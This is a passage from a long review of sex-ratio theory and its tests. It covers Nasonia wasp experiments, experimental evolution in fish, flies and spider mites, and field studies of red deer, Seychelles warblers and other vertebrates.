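Two studies published in 2004 tested this, and neither found the effect. Sarah Reece and colleagues ran eight tests with two females on each patch, where theory predicts a difference of 0.28 between the sex ratios of mothers that had mated with a brother and those that had not. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, then used five females per patch because theory predicts a larger difference there, with females that had mated with a brother producing no sons and the rest producing equal numbers of sons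 and daughters.

The researchers kept groups of eight sisters with two males. The males were brothers from the same pupa, brothers from a different pupa, or unrelated males from another strain. One female from each group then laid eggs alongside four red-eyed females. Across 373 broods, the kind of mate made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have detected a difference as small as 0.036. When they combined all ten tests from the two studies, seven results were in the predicted direction, about as many as expected by chance. The average correlation was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero.

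The females may be unable to recognise their brothers. But they had grown up in the same pupa as their brothers in only one treatment, so they could have used this as an indirect cue. Shuker and colleagues also suggest that males may make any such cue unreliable. A male passes on his genes only through daughters, so he would gain if his mate mistook him for her brother and laid fewer sons. If unrelated males evolved to resemble brothers, females that responded to the resemblance would do worse than females that ignored it.

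Kinship between the females on a patch doesn't seem to affect the sex ratio of their offspring either. Theory predicts that sisters who can recognise each other will produce far fewer sons, but neither the laboratory experiments nor the wild broods have shown this.

Females also respond to rivals that should not affect their sex ratios. *Nasonia longicornis* uses some of the same hosts as *N. vitripennis* in western North America. The two species carry different strains of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes sperm from one species largely incompatible with eggs from the other, so a son gains little by mating with the other species. In *Host acceptance and sex allocation of Nasonia wasps*, Ivens, Shuker and colleagues let pairs of females lay on the same host, either together or one after the other. The females produced similar sex ratios whether or not the rival belonged to their own species.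 Yet when they laid in turn, they were more likely to add eggs to a host already used by their own species, so they could apparently tell the two species apart.

### Information, mechanism and weak selection

A second female can count, at least roughly, the eggs already in a pupa, but she can't tell their sex. Her best sex ratio depends partly on *r*, the proportion of sons in the first brood. *Local mate competition with lethal male combat* (Abe, Kamimura and colleagues, 2003) models two wasps laying in turn and shows that the equilibrium depends on whether the second can recognise the first's sex ratio. If she can't, she does best by responding to the usual ratio.

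That will occasionally be a bad mistake. If the first female had never mated, all 40 of her eggs would be sons. The second female should then lay ten daughters, for a payoff of 10. If she responded as usual and laid six sons and four daughters, her payoff would be only about 4.5. Females that have run out of sperm cause the same problem, and Holditch and colleagues cite an estimate that they make up as many as 18% of females in wild populations.

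Running low on sperm also limits a female, physically rather than through what she knows. She may find a fresh pupa on which nine in ten of her offspring should be daughters, and have too little sperm to produce them. Holditch and colleagues gave 12 females six pupae each, one after another, and the proportion of sons rose along the series. They had mated the wasps with virgin males, which seems to increase egg-laying and so may have used up the sperm sooner than usual. Some *Nasonia* also carry parasites that change the sex ratio in ways that benefit the parasites. These include a bacterium that kills male eggs and an extra chromosome that destroys the father's other chromosomes after fertilisation, so that an egg that would have become a daughter becomes a son.

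Weak selection can lower precision even in wasps that have all the information and control they need. It may explain why fig wasps are less accurate in situations they rarely meet. Supporting this explanation requires estimates of how much the mistake reduces fitness and how often the situation arises. Weak selection could account for a small error in a common situation or a large error in a very rare one.

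Experiments can separate these limits by changing one at a time. If a lack of information causes the error, a clearer cue should improve the response. The wasps that distinguished between species when choosing a host did not do so when choosing a sex ratio, which suggests that a lack of sensory information doesn't fully explain their behaviour. If a shortage of sperm causes the error, freshly mated females facing the same rivals should not make it. To test for weak selection, an experimenter could breed for many generations from females that laid more daughters after mating with a brother. If a response evolved, the wasps must already have had the necessary genetic variation, and selection in nature had been too weak or inconsistent to produce the response. If nothing changed, it would be more likely that their nervous system had no way to connect a mate's identity with the fertilisation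 of eggs.

### Differences between females

Females given the same cues don't all respond alike. Orzack, Parker and Gladstone (1991), in *The Comparative Biology of Genetic Variation for Conditional Sex Ratio Behavior*, compared 12 strains from one natural population, each descended from a single female. They put females in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and used genetic markers to track each female's offspring. The strains' sex ratios differed significantly at every group size.

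The theory does not easily explain inherited variation in sex ratio. Under local mate competition, a female that departs from the best ratio leaves fewer descendants, so if selection had brought the population to the optimum, it should also have removed most of this variation.

The loss of fitness is not trivial. Orzack and Parker (1990), in *Genetic variation for sex ratio traits within a natural population*, estimated that the average fitness of their strains differed by about 10%, under simple assumptions about population structure. The formula for a lone female's payoff, 2 − 2*x*, where *x* is the proportion of sons, gives a similar figure for two Dutch strains that Pannebakker and colleagues used in their search for sex ratio genes. Lone females laid 13% sons in one strain and 23% in the other, which gives payoffs of 1.74 and 1.54, a difference of 11%.

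Parker and Orzack (1985), in *Genetic Variation for the Sex Ratio in NASONIA VITRIPENNIS*, selected for more sons, and in 13 to 15 generations the share of sons in lone females' broods rose from 10–20% to 45–50%. The wasps therefore have the genetic variation to evolve towards a different ratio, so something other than a lack of variation must keep the differences in the population.

Mutation may explain why some genetic variation in sex ratio persists. Pannebakker and colleagues report that a mutation that shifts the *Nasonia* sex ratio by about 1% arises once every 5 to 60 generations, and selection removes such mutations slowly. In their own crosses, genetic differences accounted for only 9.5% of the variation in sex ratio. They had expected more genetic variation than any study has observed, given the mutation rate and the strength of selection. They suggest that the genes involved also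 affect other traits that are under stronger selection.

This is a good reply to the claim that any inherited variation refutes the theory, but a less convincing explanation of why particular strains differ by 10% in fitness. Strains bred from single females, however, exaggerate the differences between typical wild wasps, whose genes mix every time unrelated wasps mate. How often females are alone on a host in nature also matters, because 23% sons is close to ideal for a female that shares a host with one other.

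Inherited differences between strains can also make a match between theory and data misleading. In the experiment on brothers as mates, one strain laid 42% sons and the other 30%. The haplodiploid version of Hamilton's formula predicts 38% for five foundresses, and the average of the two strains is 36%. A biologist who pooled the strains would have reported an excellent fit, though neither was especially close to the prediction. Orzack and Parker also found that a strain's average sex ratio in fresh pupae did not predict its ratio in used ones, so the strains don't simply differ in a general tendency to lay sons.

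### Large hosts and small ones

Experiments on other wasps have tested whether females adjust the sex of their offspring to host size. Charnov's host-quality model predicts that a wasp that lays one egg per host will put sons in the smaller hosts and daughters in the larger, regardless of absolute size. Charnov and three colleagues tested this in 1981 with *Lariophagus distinguendus*, which lays its eggs on weevil larvae inside wheat grains. They offered females hosts of two sizes. Hosts of a given size received a larger share of sons when the other hosts were larger than when they were smaller.

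Deaths among the larvae can't easily explain this result, so the mother must be responding to the other hosts she has met. *Sex Ratio and Host Size in a Parasitoid Wasp* describes females as estimating the range of sizes available and adjusting to it. The simplest version of the model predicts a sudden switch from all sons to all daughters at a certain host size, but real wasps tend to change the proportion gradually. Errors in judging size would make the switch gradual, as would uncertainty about which hosts will turn up next.

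A second species, *Spalangia cameroni*, gave similar but less consistent results. According to *Sex Ratio in a Parasitoid Wasp Spalangia cameroni*, females in the laboratory laid more daughters in larger fly pupae, and the difference came from the mothers' choices, not from offspring deaths. Pupae from a poultry house showed the pattern on two of three collection dates. The model assumes that a large host benefits a daughter more than a son. Biologists have to test this separately by comparing the reproductive success of large and small wasps of each sex. Otherwise, the only evidence for the assumption would be the behaviour it is meant to explain.

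### The *Melittobia* puzzle

Wasps of the genus *Melittobia*, which develop on the young of solitary bees and wasps, seemed for decades to be the clearest exception to Hamilton's theory. Their flightless sons mate where they were born, and only a few per cent of the offspring are male, as the theory predicts when a female lays alone. The theory also predicts that this proportion will rise when more females lay together, reaching 44% for eight, but in the laboratory it barely changed.

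Early attempts to explain why *Melittobia* females produce so few sons pointed to the males' fights to the death. If the first males to emerge kill those that emerge later, a female who arrives second gains little from extra sons. However, models of the fighting did not fully account for such low sex ratios.

In 2021 Jun Abe and colleagues proposed an explanation based on whether the mothers had dispersed. A female *Melittobia australica* may lay near the place where she emerged or fly off to find a new host. Females that stay lay alongside close relatives, so their sons compete with relatives however many mothers share the host, and a low proportion of sons remains best. Females that disperse usually lay alongside unrelated females. In wild broods from Japan, dispersed females produced a higher proportion of sons when more of them shared a host, but females that had stayed did not.

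If this is right, the laboratory experiments had tested only one of the two situations. Their females had emerged in culture tubes and never dispersed, so they would have behaved as if their companions were relatives. They could do this without recognising kin, by responding to whether they had flown. *Nasonia* females could not use the same cue, because they normally disperse before laying eggs.

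Abe and colleagues found their explanation after the puzzling result was already known, and wild females that disperse may differ from those that stay in ways other than having dispersed. A stronger test would randomly assign females to fly or stay before giving them a host. If the explanation is right, females that have flown should lay more sons than those that have not, when both share a host with strangers.

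## Evolving sex ratios in the laboratory

Counting sons and daughters doesn't show whether selection produced a population's sex ratio, because even a 1:1 ratio can arise without it. The southern platyfish, a small freshwater fish from Mexico and Central America, has three kinds of sex chromosome, W, X and Y. Basolo (2001), in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, explains that XX, WX and WY fish are female, while XY and YY fish are male. A tank with ten XX females and ten YY males has a 1:1 ratio, but all their young will be XY males.

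In experimental evolution, biologists can start a population at a sex ratio different from the predicted one, let it breed for many generations without choosing the parents, and see how the ratio changes. Parker and Orzack chose the parents when they bred *Nasonia* for more sons, so their result showed that the ratio could change but not which ratio natural selection would favour.

Fixing the adult ratio by hand doesn't test the theory either. *Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios* (2026) describes lines of bulb mites that researchers kept at three females to one male, or the reverse, by picking out adults each generation. Removing adults at random acts like death after parental care has ended, which doesn't change the ratio parents should produce.

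### Back to equality

The sex of the Atlantic silverside, a small coastal fish, depends partly on genes and partly on temperature, with cool water producing more females and warm water more males. Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, kept five populations at constant temperatures that at first gave highly skewed ratios. The experiment ran for five to six years, which is roughly five or six generations because silversides live for about a year. The scarcer sex became more common until the numbers were balanced. Adaptation to tanks might also have shifted the ratio, but there is no obvious reason that shift would have stopped at one half.

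Fisher's argument predicts equal numbers of sons and daughters only if both take equal resources to raise, and Basolo objects that the experimenters didn't check this. The objection seems weak for silversides, because the mother lays her eggs and leaves before temperature affects the sex of the young, so she can hardly have invested more in one sex.

Basolo's test, published in 1994, used platyfish. A platyfish mother's investment ends when she gives birth, and Basolo found no difference in the resources needed to produce sons and daughters. Her populations started with unequal sex ratios and moved towards equality along paths that computer simulations had predicted. Predicting the path is a harder test than predicting the 1:1 endpoint, because a model with the wrong genetics could still get the endpoint right.

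The sex ratio of a platyfish population can change quickly because it differs so much between families. Four of the six possible crosses give equal numbers of sons and daughters on average. But a WX female and an XY male have 25% sons on average, and an XX female and a YY male have only sons. Suppose a tank starts with only WX females and XY males, and that in each generation the fish mate at random and die before their young breed. The first brood is 25% male, the second 42% and the third 49%. The few males in the first brood all carry a Y chromosome and father the entire second brood, so Y chromosomes become more common.

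In the 2001 experiment, Basolo stocked two outdoor tanks with 104 fish each, half of them male. She chose the mix of chromosomes so that neither the sex ratio nor the mix should change if all fish of the same sex were equally fit. They weren't, because her X chromosomes carried a gene for early maturity, which let XX females breed at 7–11 weeks, while WX females needed 13–17. After 28 weeks the share of XX females had risen from 4% of all fish to 14% in both tanks, and the share of WY females had fallen. The proportion of males was 0.47 in one tank and 0.49 in the other, neither significantly different from one half.

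Fisher's theory predicted the sex ratio correctly without predicting which genes would produce it. The populations in the tanks may not quite have reached equilibrium, though. If the fish that Basolo counted had mated at random, about 53% of their young would have been male.

### Why the flies took so long

The slowest of these experiments used the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata*. Some males father mostly daughters because they carry an X chromosome that interferes with sperm carrying a Y. Carvalho and Klaczko (1997), in *Polymorphism for Y-linked suppressors of sex-ratio in two natural populations*, describe Y chromosomes that suppress this effect. *Autosomal suppressors of sex-ratio in Drosophila mediopunctata* (1993) reports at least four suppressor genes on the autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y.

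Fisher's argument applies to autosomal genes, which mothers and fathers pass equally to sons and daughters, but not to genes on a male's X, which he passes only to daughters.

In 1998 Antonio Bernardo Carvalho and colleagues reported that autosomal suppressors accumulated in populations where the distorting X had reduced males to 16%. After 49 generations, 32% of the flies were male. The researchers estimated that reaching 49% would take about 330 generations, or 29 years, even though the flies had a great deal of genetic variation.

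Shaw and Mohler's payoff shows why the approach is so slow. If a proportion *p* of the population's young are male, a parent whose own proportion is *x* has fitness

*W* = ½[*x*/*p* + (1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)].

Raising *x* therefore raises fitness at a rate of (1 − 2*p*)/2*p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks to zero as *p* approaches one half. The change in the population over one generation is roughly this rate times the heritable variance in *x*. That variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely parents differ, counting only the differences they pass on to their young. The table gives the change for two amounts of heritable variation.

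| Males in the population | Fitness gained from one percentage point more sons | Change per generation, standard deviation of 5 points | Change per generation, standard deviation of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5% | 0.63 points | 0.16 points |
| 32% | 0.83% | 0.21 points | 0.05 points |
| 45% | 0.20% | 0.05 points | 0.013 points |
| 49% | 0.04% | 0.01 points | 0.0025 points |

With a standard deviation of five percentage points, a population takes about 47 generations to go from 16% males to 32%, and about 280 more to reach 49%. Halving the standard deviation quadruples these times. The five-point figure was chosen to fit the flies' first 49 generations. But the suppressors act only in fathers, which halves the response, so the standard deviation among males must have been about seven points. The calculation also assumes that the variation never runs down, so it probably underestimates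 how long the change takes.

*Temperature-Dependent Sex Determination in Vertebrates* (Valenzuela and Lance, 2004) reports that incubation temperature determines sex in every crocodilian studied and in many turtles. A changing climate could therefore skew these animals' sex ratios. A turtle population with a generation time of 20 years and the same heritable variation as the flies would need nearly a thousand years to go from 16% males to 32%.

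### Species with little to select on

Conover and Van Voorhees, Basolo, and Carvalho all needed unusual animals, because a sex ratio can't evolve unless parents differ genetically in the proportion of sons and daughters they produce. Ordinary sex chromosomes leave much less of this variation, which matters a great deal in birds and mammals. The experiments show that selection can return a skewed population to an equal sex ratio, but they don't show that selection keeps species with X and Y chromosomes at that ratio.

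*Evolution of Outcrossing in Experimental Populations of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how researchers kept populations of a tiny worm with separate males and females for 100 generations. They individually mated 27 males from the start of the experiment and 37 from the end to standard females and counted the young. The average sex ratio was as expected both times. Fisher would have predicted this, but half of a male worm's sperm carry an X in any case, so the ratio would probably have stayed the same without selection.

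A skewed population may also die out before selection can correct the ratio. In 1977 Terrence Lyttle showed that a distorter producing mostly males could eliminate caged populations of *Drosophila melanogaster*. In an experiment published in 1981, flies with abnormal numbers of sex chromosomes neutralised the distortion. A biologist who asked only which sex ratio a parent should choose would not have predicted either outcome.

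### Spider mites on small patches

Experiments on the return to a 1:1 sex ratio test Fisher's part of the theory. Hamilton's part predicts that a population in which brothers compete for mates will evolve an excess of daughters. Emilie Macke and colleagues tested this in a 2011 study of the two-spotted spider mite, a plant pest. Like *Nasonia*, the mite is haplodiploid, and its males usually mate on the patch of leaf where they were born. The researchers kept populations under different levels of local mate competition, and those under more intense competition evolved a higher proportion of daughters, as Hamilton's theory predicts.

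Macke's team also tested whether the mites could still adjust their sex ratio to the number of females on a patch. Populations that had evolved under weaker competition could, but those that had evolved under constant, intense competition had lost the ability.

Selection stops maintaining an ability that goes unused, but disuse alone can't explain the loss, because the mites under weaker competition also lived in constant conditions and kept the ability. Inbreeding may explain the difference. When brothers and sisters mate generation after generation, each family line quickly loses genetic variation, and the genes behind the adjustment could disappear by chance. Alternatively, females under weaker competition may still have benefited from adjusting, because some mothers lay more eggs than others even on patches with the same number of mothers.

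Duncan, Marinosci and colleagues (2023), in *Transgenerational cues about local mate competition affect offspring sex ratios*, raised a different problem using mites from the same original stock. They put females on leaf patches either alone or in groups of 15, with the same area of leaf per mite. The two treatments produced similar sex ratios. The researchers then put the daughters on patches of their own, and those whose mothers had shared a patch produced a higher proportion of sons. Mating with a brother made no difference, as in *Nasonia*.

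In Macke's tests, mother and daughter had lived among the same number of females, so the daughters that adjusted their sex ratio may have been responding to their mothers' patch rather than their own. PCI Evolutionary Biology's *Maternal effects in sex-ratio adjustment* (2018), a commentary with published reviews, calls this an alternative explanation for the apparently rapid evolution.

That seems too strong. Macke and colleagues measured the mites after two generations at the test density. An effect lasting one generation could explain how a mite adjusts, but not why mites from one population adjusted and those from another did not when both had the same recent experience. One reviewer offered a simpler explanation of Duncan's own result. The daughters had grown up on their mothers' patches, so they could have responded to the crowding there without any signal from their mothers.

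### When the mites missed the prediction

A second evolution experiment on spider mites, reported by Rodrigues, Torralba Sáez and colleagues (2021) in *Consequences of population structure for sex allocation and sexual conflict*, was much less successful. Each population consisted of 48 leaf patches with two females on each. In some populations the researchers mixed all the daughters before pairing them, and in others they always moved two females from the same patch together. They also let productive patches contribute more daughters to the next generation in some populations, and took the same number from every patch in others. Combining these conditions gave four treatments, each with three replicate populations, and the experiment ran for 33 generations.

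For mixed females whose patches contribute in proportion to their output, the haplodiploid version of Hamilton's formula gives 0.214. The answer changes if every patch contributes equally. An extra daughter then takes a place from another daughter on the same patch, so a female gains only by increasing her share of the patch's daughters or of its matings. If the two females produce proportions *x* and *y* of sons, the payoff of the first is

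(1 − *x*)/(2 − *x* − *y*) + *x*/(*x* + *y*),

and the ratio that is the best reply to itself is one half. The usual correction for haplodiploid inbreeding lowers it to about 0.43.

When the two females come from the same patch, they are often close relatives, so they should produce fewer sons, as sister foundresses should. If productive patches also contribute more, theory predicts the strongest bias towards daughters.

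| Source of each pair | Contribution of each patch | Predicted proportion of sons | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patches | By output | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Different patches | Equal | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Same patch | By output | Below 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Same patch | Equal | No selection expected | Died out |

Only the first treatment matched its prediction. The researchers started the experiment by combining ten wild-caught populations with sex ratios of 0.22 to 0.40, so the final ratio of 0.19 suggests that the mites evolved to produce a higher proportion of daughters. But the statistical test was less demanding than it looks, because it treated about 70 females as independent when they came from only a few replicate populations.

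The second treatment may have needed more time. Under the payoff above, a female in a population with a sex ratio of 0.24 gains about 0.7% in fitness for each extra percentage point of sons, or about 0.5% after the haplodiploid correction. If the mites had as much heritable variation as the flies, 33 generations would have moved the ratio by only four or five percentage points. Rodrigues and colleagues also found that females who laid a larger share of a patch's eggs produced proportionally more daughters, which could have lowered the average sex ratio.

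The third treatment is more troubling for the theory, because those mites produced more sons than the mixed ones, not fewer as predicted. An inability to recognise relatives can't explain this. Every female in the treatment shared her patch with a neighbour from the same source, so a fixed low proportion of sons could have evolved without recognition.

Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that inbreeding made the broods small and sickly. A mother with few surviving young risks having no son, so she may benefit from producing extra sons as insurance. The extinctions partly support this explanation. All three populations in the fourth treatment died out after generation 14, and one in the third died out at generation 22, because the females left either no offspring or only sons. Unmated females produce only sons, so some patches had probably run out of males.

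This explanation came after the result, but researchers could test it by adding a few males to every patch. Mothers would then no longer need sons as insurance, and the mites should evolve towards the low ratio the theory predicts, if inbreeding has left them enough genetic variation.

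## Field studies of birds and mammals

A female wasp or spider mite produces a son by leaving an egg unfertilised. In birds and mammals, sex chromosomes determine the sex of the young, and it is not obvious that a mother can control it. But biologists have spent decades testing whether wild mothers adjust the sex of their young as the Trivers–Willard hypothesis and the models of local resource competition and enhancement predict.

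### Red deer on Rum

Tim Clutton-Brock, Steve Albon and Fiona Guinness reported the best-known mammal case in 1984. They followed individually known red deer on Rum, an island off the west coast of Scotland. Red deer stags fight over groups of females, called hinds. The hinds also have a dominance order, and dominant hinds bore a higher proportion of sons than subordinate ones.

*Great expectations* (1986), a later paper by the same team, compares the breeding success of sons and daughters. Sons did better than daughters when their mothers ranked above the median, and daughters did better when their mothers ranked lower, as Trivers and Willard had supposed. Each group of mothers also tended to produce the sex that did better for them. Later records from Rum suggest a reason, since stags that were heavier at birth had more young over their lifetimes, while a hind's birth weight had no detectable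 effect on how many young she had.

Kruuk and colleagues (1999), in *Population density affects sex ratio variation in red deer*, found that the pattern disappeared once the deer had become more numerous. The proportion of males among all calves fell as density rose and after wet winters, both of which leave pregnant hinds short of food. Fewer hinds gave birth under the same conditions, which suggests that male foetuses were dying. In *Deer destiny determined by density* (1999), Cockburn explains that males grow faster than females, so more of them die during development when food is short.

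These deaths might explain the original finding. If subordinate hinds ate less, they may have lost more male foetuses, which would leave dominant hinds with a higher proportion of sons at birth without adjusting the sex of their offspring. The gap should then have widened as food ran short, but it closed. This counts against the explanation, though not decisively, because the dominant hinds may also have been hungry by then.

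Studies of other populations don't clearly replicate the Rum results. *Relationships between sex ratio, climate and density in red deer* (Mysterud, Yoccoz and colleagues, 2000) contrasts Rum with part of Norway, where another team had found that the proportion of male calves rose with density. *Sex-ratio variation in Soay sheep* reports that neither the weather nor a mother's age or weight explained the sex of her lambs.

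### The Seychelles warbler

The effect in the Seychelles warbler was much larger. When Jan Komdeur began studying this small songbird in 1985, the whole species lived on Cousin, an island of 29 hectares. Most females lay a single egg. Some of the young, mostly daughters, stay on their parents' territory and help raise later chicks. One or two helpers increase the number of young the parents raise where insects are plentiful, but helpers reduce it on poor territories because they eat food the family needs. Parents on poor territories should therefore have sons, who leave, and parents on rich territories should have daughters until they have enough help.

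Komdeur and three colleagues reported this pattern in 1997, using DNA from nestlings' blood to identify their sex. Pairs without helpers had 77% sons on poor territories and 13% on rich ones, and embryo deaths did not explain the difference. On rich territories, pairs with two helpers switched to producing sons, although the evidence came from a single year.

Birds on rich territories might have differed from the rest in age or health, so the researchers also moved pairs from poor territories to rich ones. These pairs switched from producing mostly sons to producing mostly daughters. Komdeur, Magrath and Krackow (2002), in *Pre-ovulation control of hatchling sex ratio in the Seychelles warbler*, then examined when the mother controls the sex of her offspring. Pairs in very rich, empty habitat often laid two eggs, a day apart, and both were usually female. A mother who discarded male eggs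 after ovulation would have needed longer than a day to replace them. This suggests that she controls sex before ovulation, which is possible in birds because the egg, not the sperm, carries the chromosome that determines sex.

*Revisiting Komdeur et al. 1997* (Sridhar 2020), an interview with Komdeur, reports that the warblers he moved to the island of Aride in 1988 all found rich territories and produced almost nothing but daughters for about three years. Komdeur thinks this slowed population growth because the daughters lacked mates. A biologist who asked what a mother should choose on a nearly empty island would probably have said sons, because males were scarce and daughters had little reason to stay and help when there were vacant territories nearby. The mothers seem to have responded to territory richness, a cue that had worked on the crowded island of Cousin.

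The pattern on Cousin has since disappeared. Borger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A path analysis disentangling determinants of natal dispersal*, used data on 808 offspring of 339 mothers from 1996 to 2018 and found no evidence that territory quality or helpers affected the sex of the young. They took many of the blood samples after the young had left the nest, so their data omit chicks that died early. Those deaths might partly hide a difference as large as 77% against 13%, but they could hardly hide it completely.

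Komdeur's explanation is that native trees replaced the old coconut plantation, nearly every territory became rich, and mothers no longer had a reason to adjust the sex ratio of their offspring. This explanation is incomplete, because he had expected rich territories everywhere to bring an excess of daughters, but the sexes were equal.

Borger, Komdeur and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation in *The effect of environmental change on plastic sex-ratio strategies*. Mothers inherited a rule that linked territory quality to the chance of having a son, and the rule evolved for five million breeding seasons before the poorer territories improved. In the populations that survived, the rule shifted to fit the new range of territories, but the chance of having a son always still depended on territory quality. In some runs, mothers went on having daughters for so long that no males were left.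 When the improvement was fast and there were 100 territories, about as many as on Cousin, 7 of 50 populations died out this way. Borger and colleagues conclude that the missing trend needs another explanation.

In an earlier version of the model, from the same group, very similar patterns evolved even when sons and daughters did not differ in how much they helped or how readily they left home. So even if the 1997 pattern was entirely real, it is weak evidence that the benefit of having helpers produced it. The transfers are still good evidence that mothers could control the sex of an egg at the time.

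### What the combined studies found

Because results varied so much between populations, biologists turned to meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Maternal dominance, maternal condition, and offspring sex ratio in ungulate mammals* (Sheldon and West, 2004) combined 37 studies of 18 species of hoofed mammals. The average correlation between a mother's condition and the proportion of males among her young was +0.09, which was statistically significant but small.

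The table shows the sex ratios that the correlations imply if half of all births are male and we divide the mothers into a better half and a worse half. The last column gives the number of births a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Studies | Correlation | Sons, better half | Sons, worse half | Births needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 0.09 | 54.5% | 45.5% | About 970 |
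| Dominance, measured before conception | 0.17 to 0.25 | 58.5–62.5% | 37.5–41.5% | About 125 to 270 |
| Body measures, taken after conception | 0.05 to 0.06 | 52.5–53% | 47–47.5% | About 2,200 to 3,100 |

Many field studies of large mammals record far fewer than 970 births, so we should expect a mixture of positive and null results even if the average effect is real. We should also expect that mixture if there is no effect and journals prefer positive results.

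The measurements made before conception are probably more reliable than the others, because pregnancy changes a mother's weight, and a son, who grows faster, may use more of her reserves than a daughter does. A hind weighed after giving birth to a son could therefore look thin because she had a son, which would hide a tendency for well-fed hinds to have sons. Elissa Cameron reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of mammals, also in 2004. The results overall were contradictory, but almost all the studies that measured condition around the time of conception found more sons among mothers in good condition. She suggested that high glucose levels favour the survival of male embryos in their first days, which would allow mothers to adjust the sex ratio without a specialised mechanism.

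Sheldon and West also found a stronger relationship in species whose males are much larger than their females. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the overall average, because males in such species usually fight intensely over mates, so a strong son should be worth most. However, if underfed mothers generally tend to lose male foetuses, that might produce some of the same pattern, since male foetuses probably need the most extra food in those species.

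In 2002, Gillian Brown and Joan Silk pooled data on primate mothers' rank and the sex of their infants and found no consistent relationship. Results varied between studies about as much as chance would produce in small samples. Wild and West suggest that high-ranking primate mothers have a reason to favour daughters, who often inherit their rank, and that this may cancel the advantage of having strong sons. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after Brown and Silk had reported their result.

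Local resource competition has predicted primate sex ratios somewhat better than Trivers–Willard, perhaps because its tests compare species. Christopher Johnson found in 1988 that the proportion of sons at birth was higher in primate species whose females competed more for resources or dispersed less. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that among populations of the brushtail possum, an Australian marsupial, sons were also more common where females competed more for dens.

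In 2005, Ashleigh Griffin, Sheldon and West combined studies of cooperative breeders, species in which helpers assist parents in raising young. Parents without helpers tended to overproduce the helping sex, especially in species whose helpers did more to increase the number of young raised. The second result is more persuasive, because one would not expect a chance bias towards the helping sex to vary with the value of help. But the analysis included the Seychelles warbler, whose pattern later vanished, and there are clear exceptions. *No evidence for adaptive sex ratio adjustment in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2023) describes a species in which helpers are useful but parents did not adjust the sex ratio of their young.

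A related prediction is that a female with an attractive mate should have more sons, since they may inherit his looks. Nancy Burley reported this in captive zebra finches in 1981, but later attempts to replicate the result failed. One population of blue tits showed the effect, while in another its direction changed from year to year. In *Adult Sex‐Ratio Bias Does Not Lead to Detectable Adaptive Offspring Sex Allocation*, Crowther, Adams and colleagues (2024) report that meta-analyses found a weak relationship, which was clearest where researchers had shown that females prefer the male trait being studied.

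### When theory predicts the opposite

A failed prediction counts against a theory only if the theory makes that prediction. The Trivers–Willard prediction can reverse when daughters inherit their mother's rank or territory, because how well grandchildren will do matters as well as how many there are.

Suppose that a mother on a good territory would have four grandchildren through a son and three through a daughter. The son leaves, and his young grow up on average territories, so each counts as 1. The daughter inherits the good territory, so each of her young counts as 1.5. Her young total 4.5 and his total 4, so the mother should have the daughter, although a field biologist who only counted grandchildren would have predicted a son.

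In Wild and West's model, when a good start in life made sons 2.5 times as competitive and daughters 1.5 times, the original prediction emerged gradually as more daughters dispersed. With figures of 7.7 and 7.2, mothers on good territories favoured daughters over a wide range of dispersal rates, then switched abruptly to favouring sons. The model also helps to explain why birds and mammals rarely show the switch from all daughters to all sons that simpler models predict. When some daughters stay at home, mothers on good and poor territories alike can do best by having some of each sex.

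In 2015 Susanne Schindler and colleagues added survival, growth and age at breeding to the model, using data from wild bighorn sheep and Columbian ground squirrels. For the sheep, it made the usual prediction that sons are worth more to large mothers and daughters are worth more to small ones, but for the squirrels it predicted the reverse. Lowering one male survival parameter by 1% changed the shape of the squirrel prediction, and few field studies can measure survival that precisely. The researchers concluded that a correlation between a mother's condition and the sex of her young can't by itself show that she adjusts their sex ratio adaptively.

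Dominant red deer mothers had more sons, but this supports the theory only because Clutton-Brock's team had also measured how well the sons and daughters did. Comparisons between species avoid part of this problem. Wild and West argue that it is easier to predict where sex-ratio adjustment should be stronger than which direction it should take in any one species.

### Control and foresight

Even with better models, sex ratios in mammals would be somewhat hard to predict, because a mammal has much less control over her offspring's sex than a wasp does. Unless she can favour sperm carrying an X or a Y chromosome, she can change the sex only by losing an embryo and conceiving again.

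Suppose an offspring of the better sex is worth 1.2 to its mother and one of the other sex is worth 1. If she discards an embryo of the worse sex, she has an even chance of either sex next time, for an average of 1.1. Replacing the embryo benefits her only if the delay reduces the offspring's prospects by less than about 9%. For an animal that bears one calf a year and must wean it before winter, a delay can easily reduce them by more. Female birds are better placed because they can in principle control which chromosome goes into the egg, and the warblers apparently did.

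The gain from adjustment is also smaller, or at least less certain, than in wasps. A lone *Nasonia* female nearly doubles her reproductive success by having few sons, because this reduces competition between brothers, which hardly ever matters in vertebrates. The gain can also be hard to work out, as it was in the warbler. Komdeur had counted daughters on rich territories as helpers, but later genetic tests showed that 44% of female helpers laid eggs of their own, often in their mother's nest, so a daughter could be a rival as well as a help. He now thinks researchers would have to follow families for many years to know which sex was better.

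In 2002, Stuart West and Ben Sheldon drew attention to another limit, how well parents can foresee the conditions their young will meet. A wasp inspects a pupa when she lays her eggs in it, and her sons mate there within a day or so of emerging. A stag does not compete seriously for hinds until he is several years old, and by then the population may have doubled.

Boreal owls face this problem within a single summer, because they feed mainly on voles and mice whose numbers fluctuate widely. Zárybnická, Brejšková and colleagues (2025), in *Fledgling Sex Ratio Is Determined by Egg Loss, Hatching Order, Nestling Mortality*, studied 542 young from 140 nests in Czechia over 18 years. More males left the nest in years with plenty of food, though only in broods where at least one chick had died. This is the opposite of the usual expectation for birds of prey, which is that parents will raise more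 of the smaller sex, in this species males, when food is short. Male and female chicks had no detectable difference in their chance of dying, so it is unclear how the difference between years arose.

Patterns found only in particular kinds of brood are more likely to be due to chance, and earlier studies of the same species had disagreed about whether food matters at all. The paper's survey of other birds of prey shows similar disagreement. In common buzzards, for example, *Territory Quality and Plumage Morph Predict Offspring Sex Ratio Variation* (Chakarov, Pauli and colleagues, 2015) found that territory quality predicted the chicks' sex, while brood size and laying date did not.

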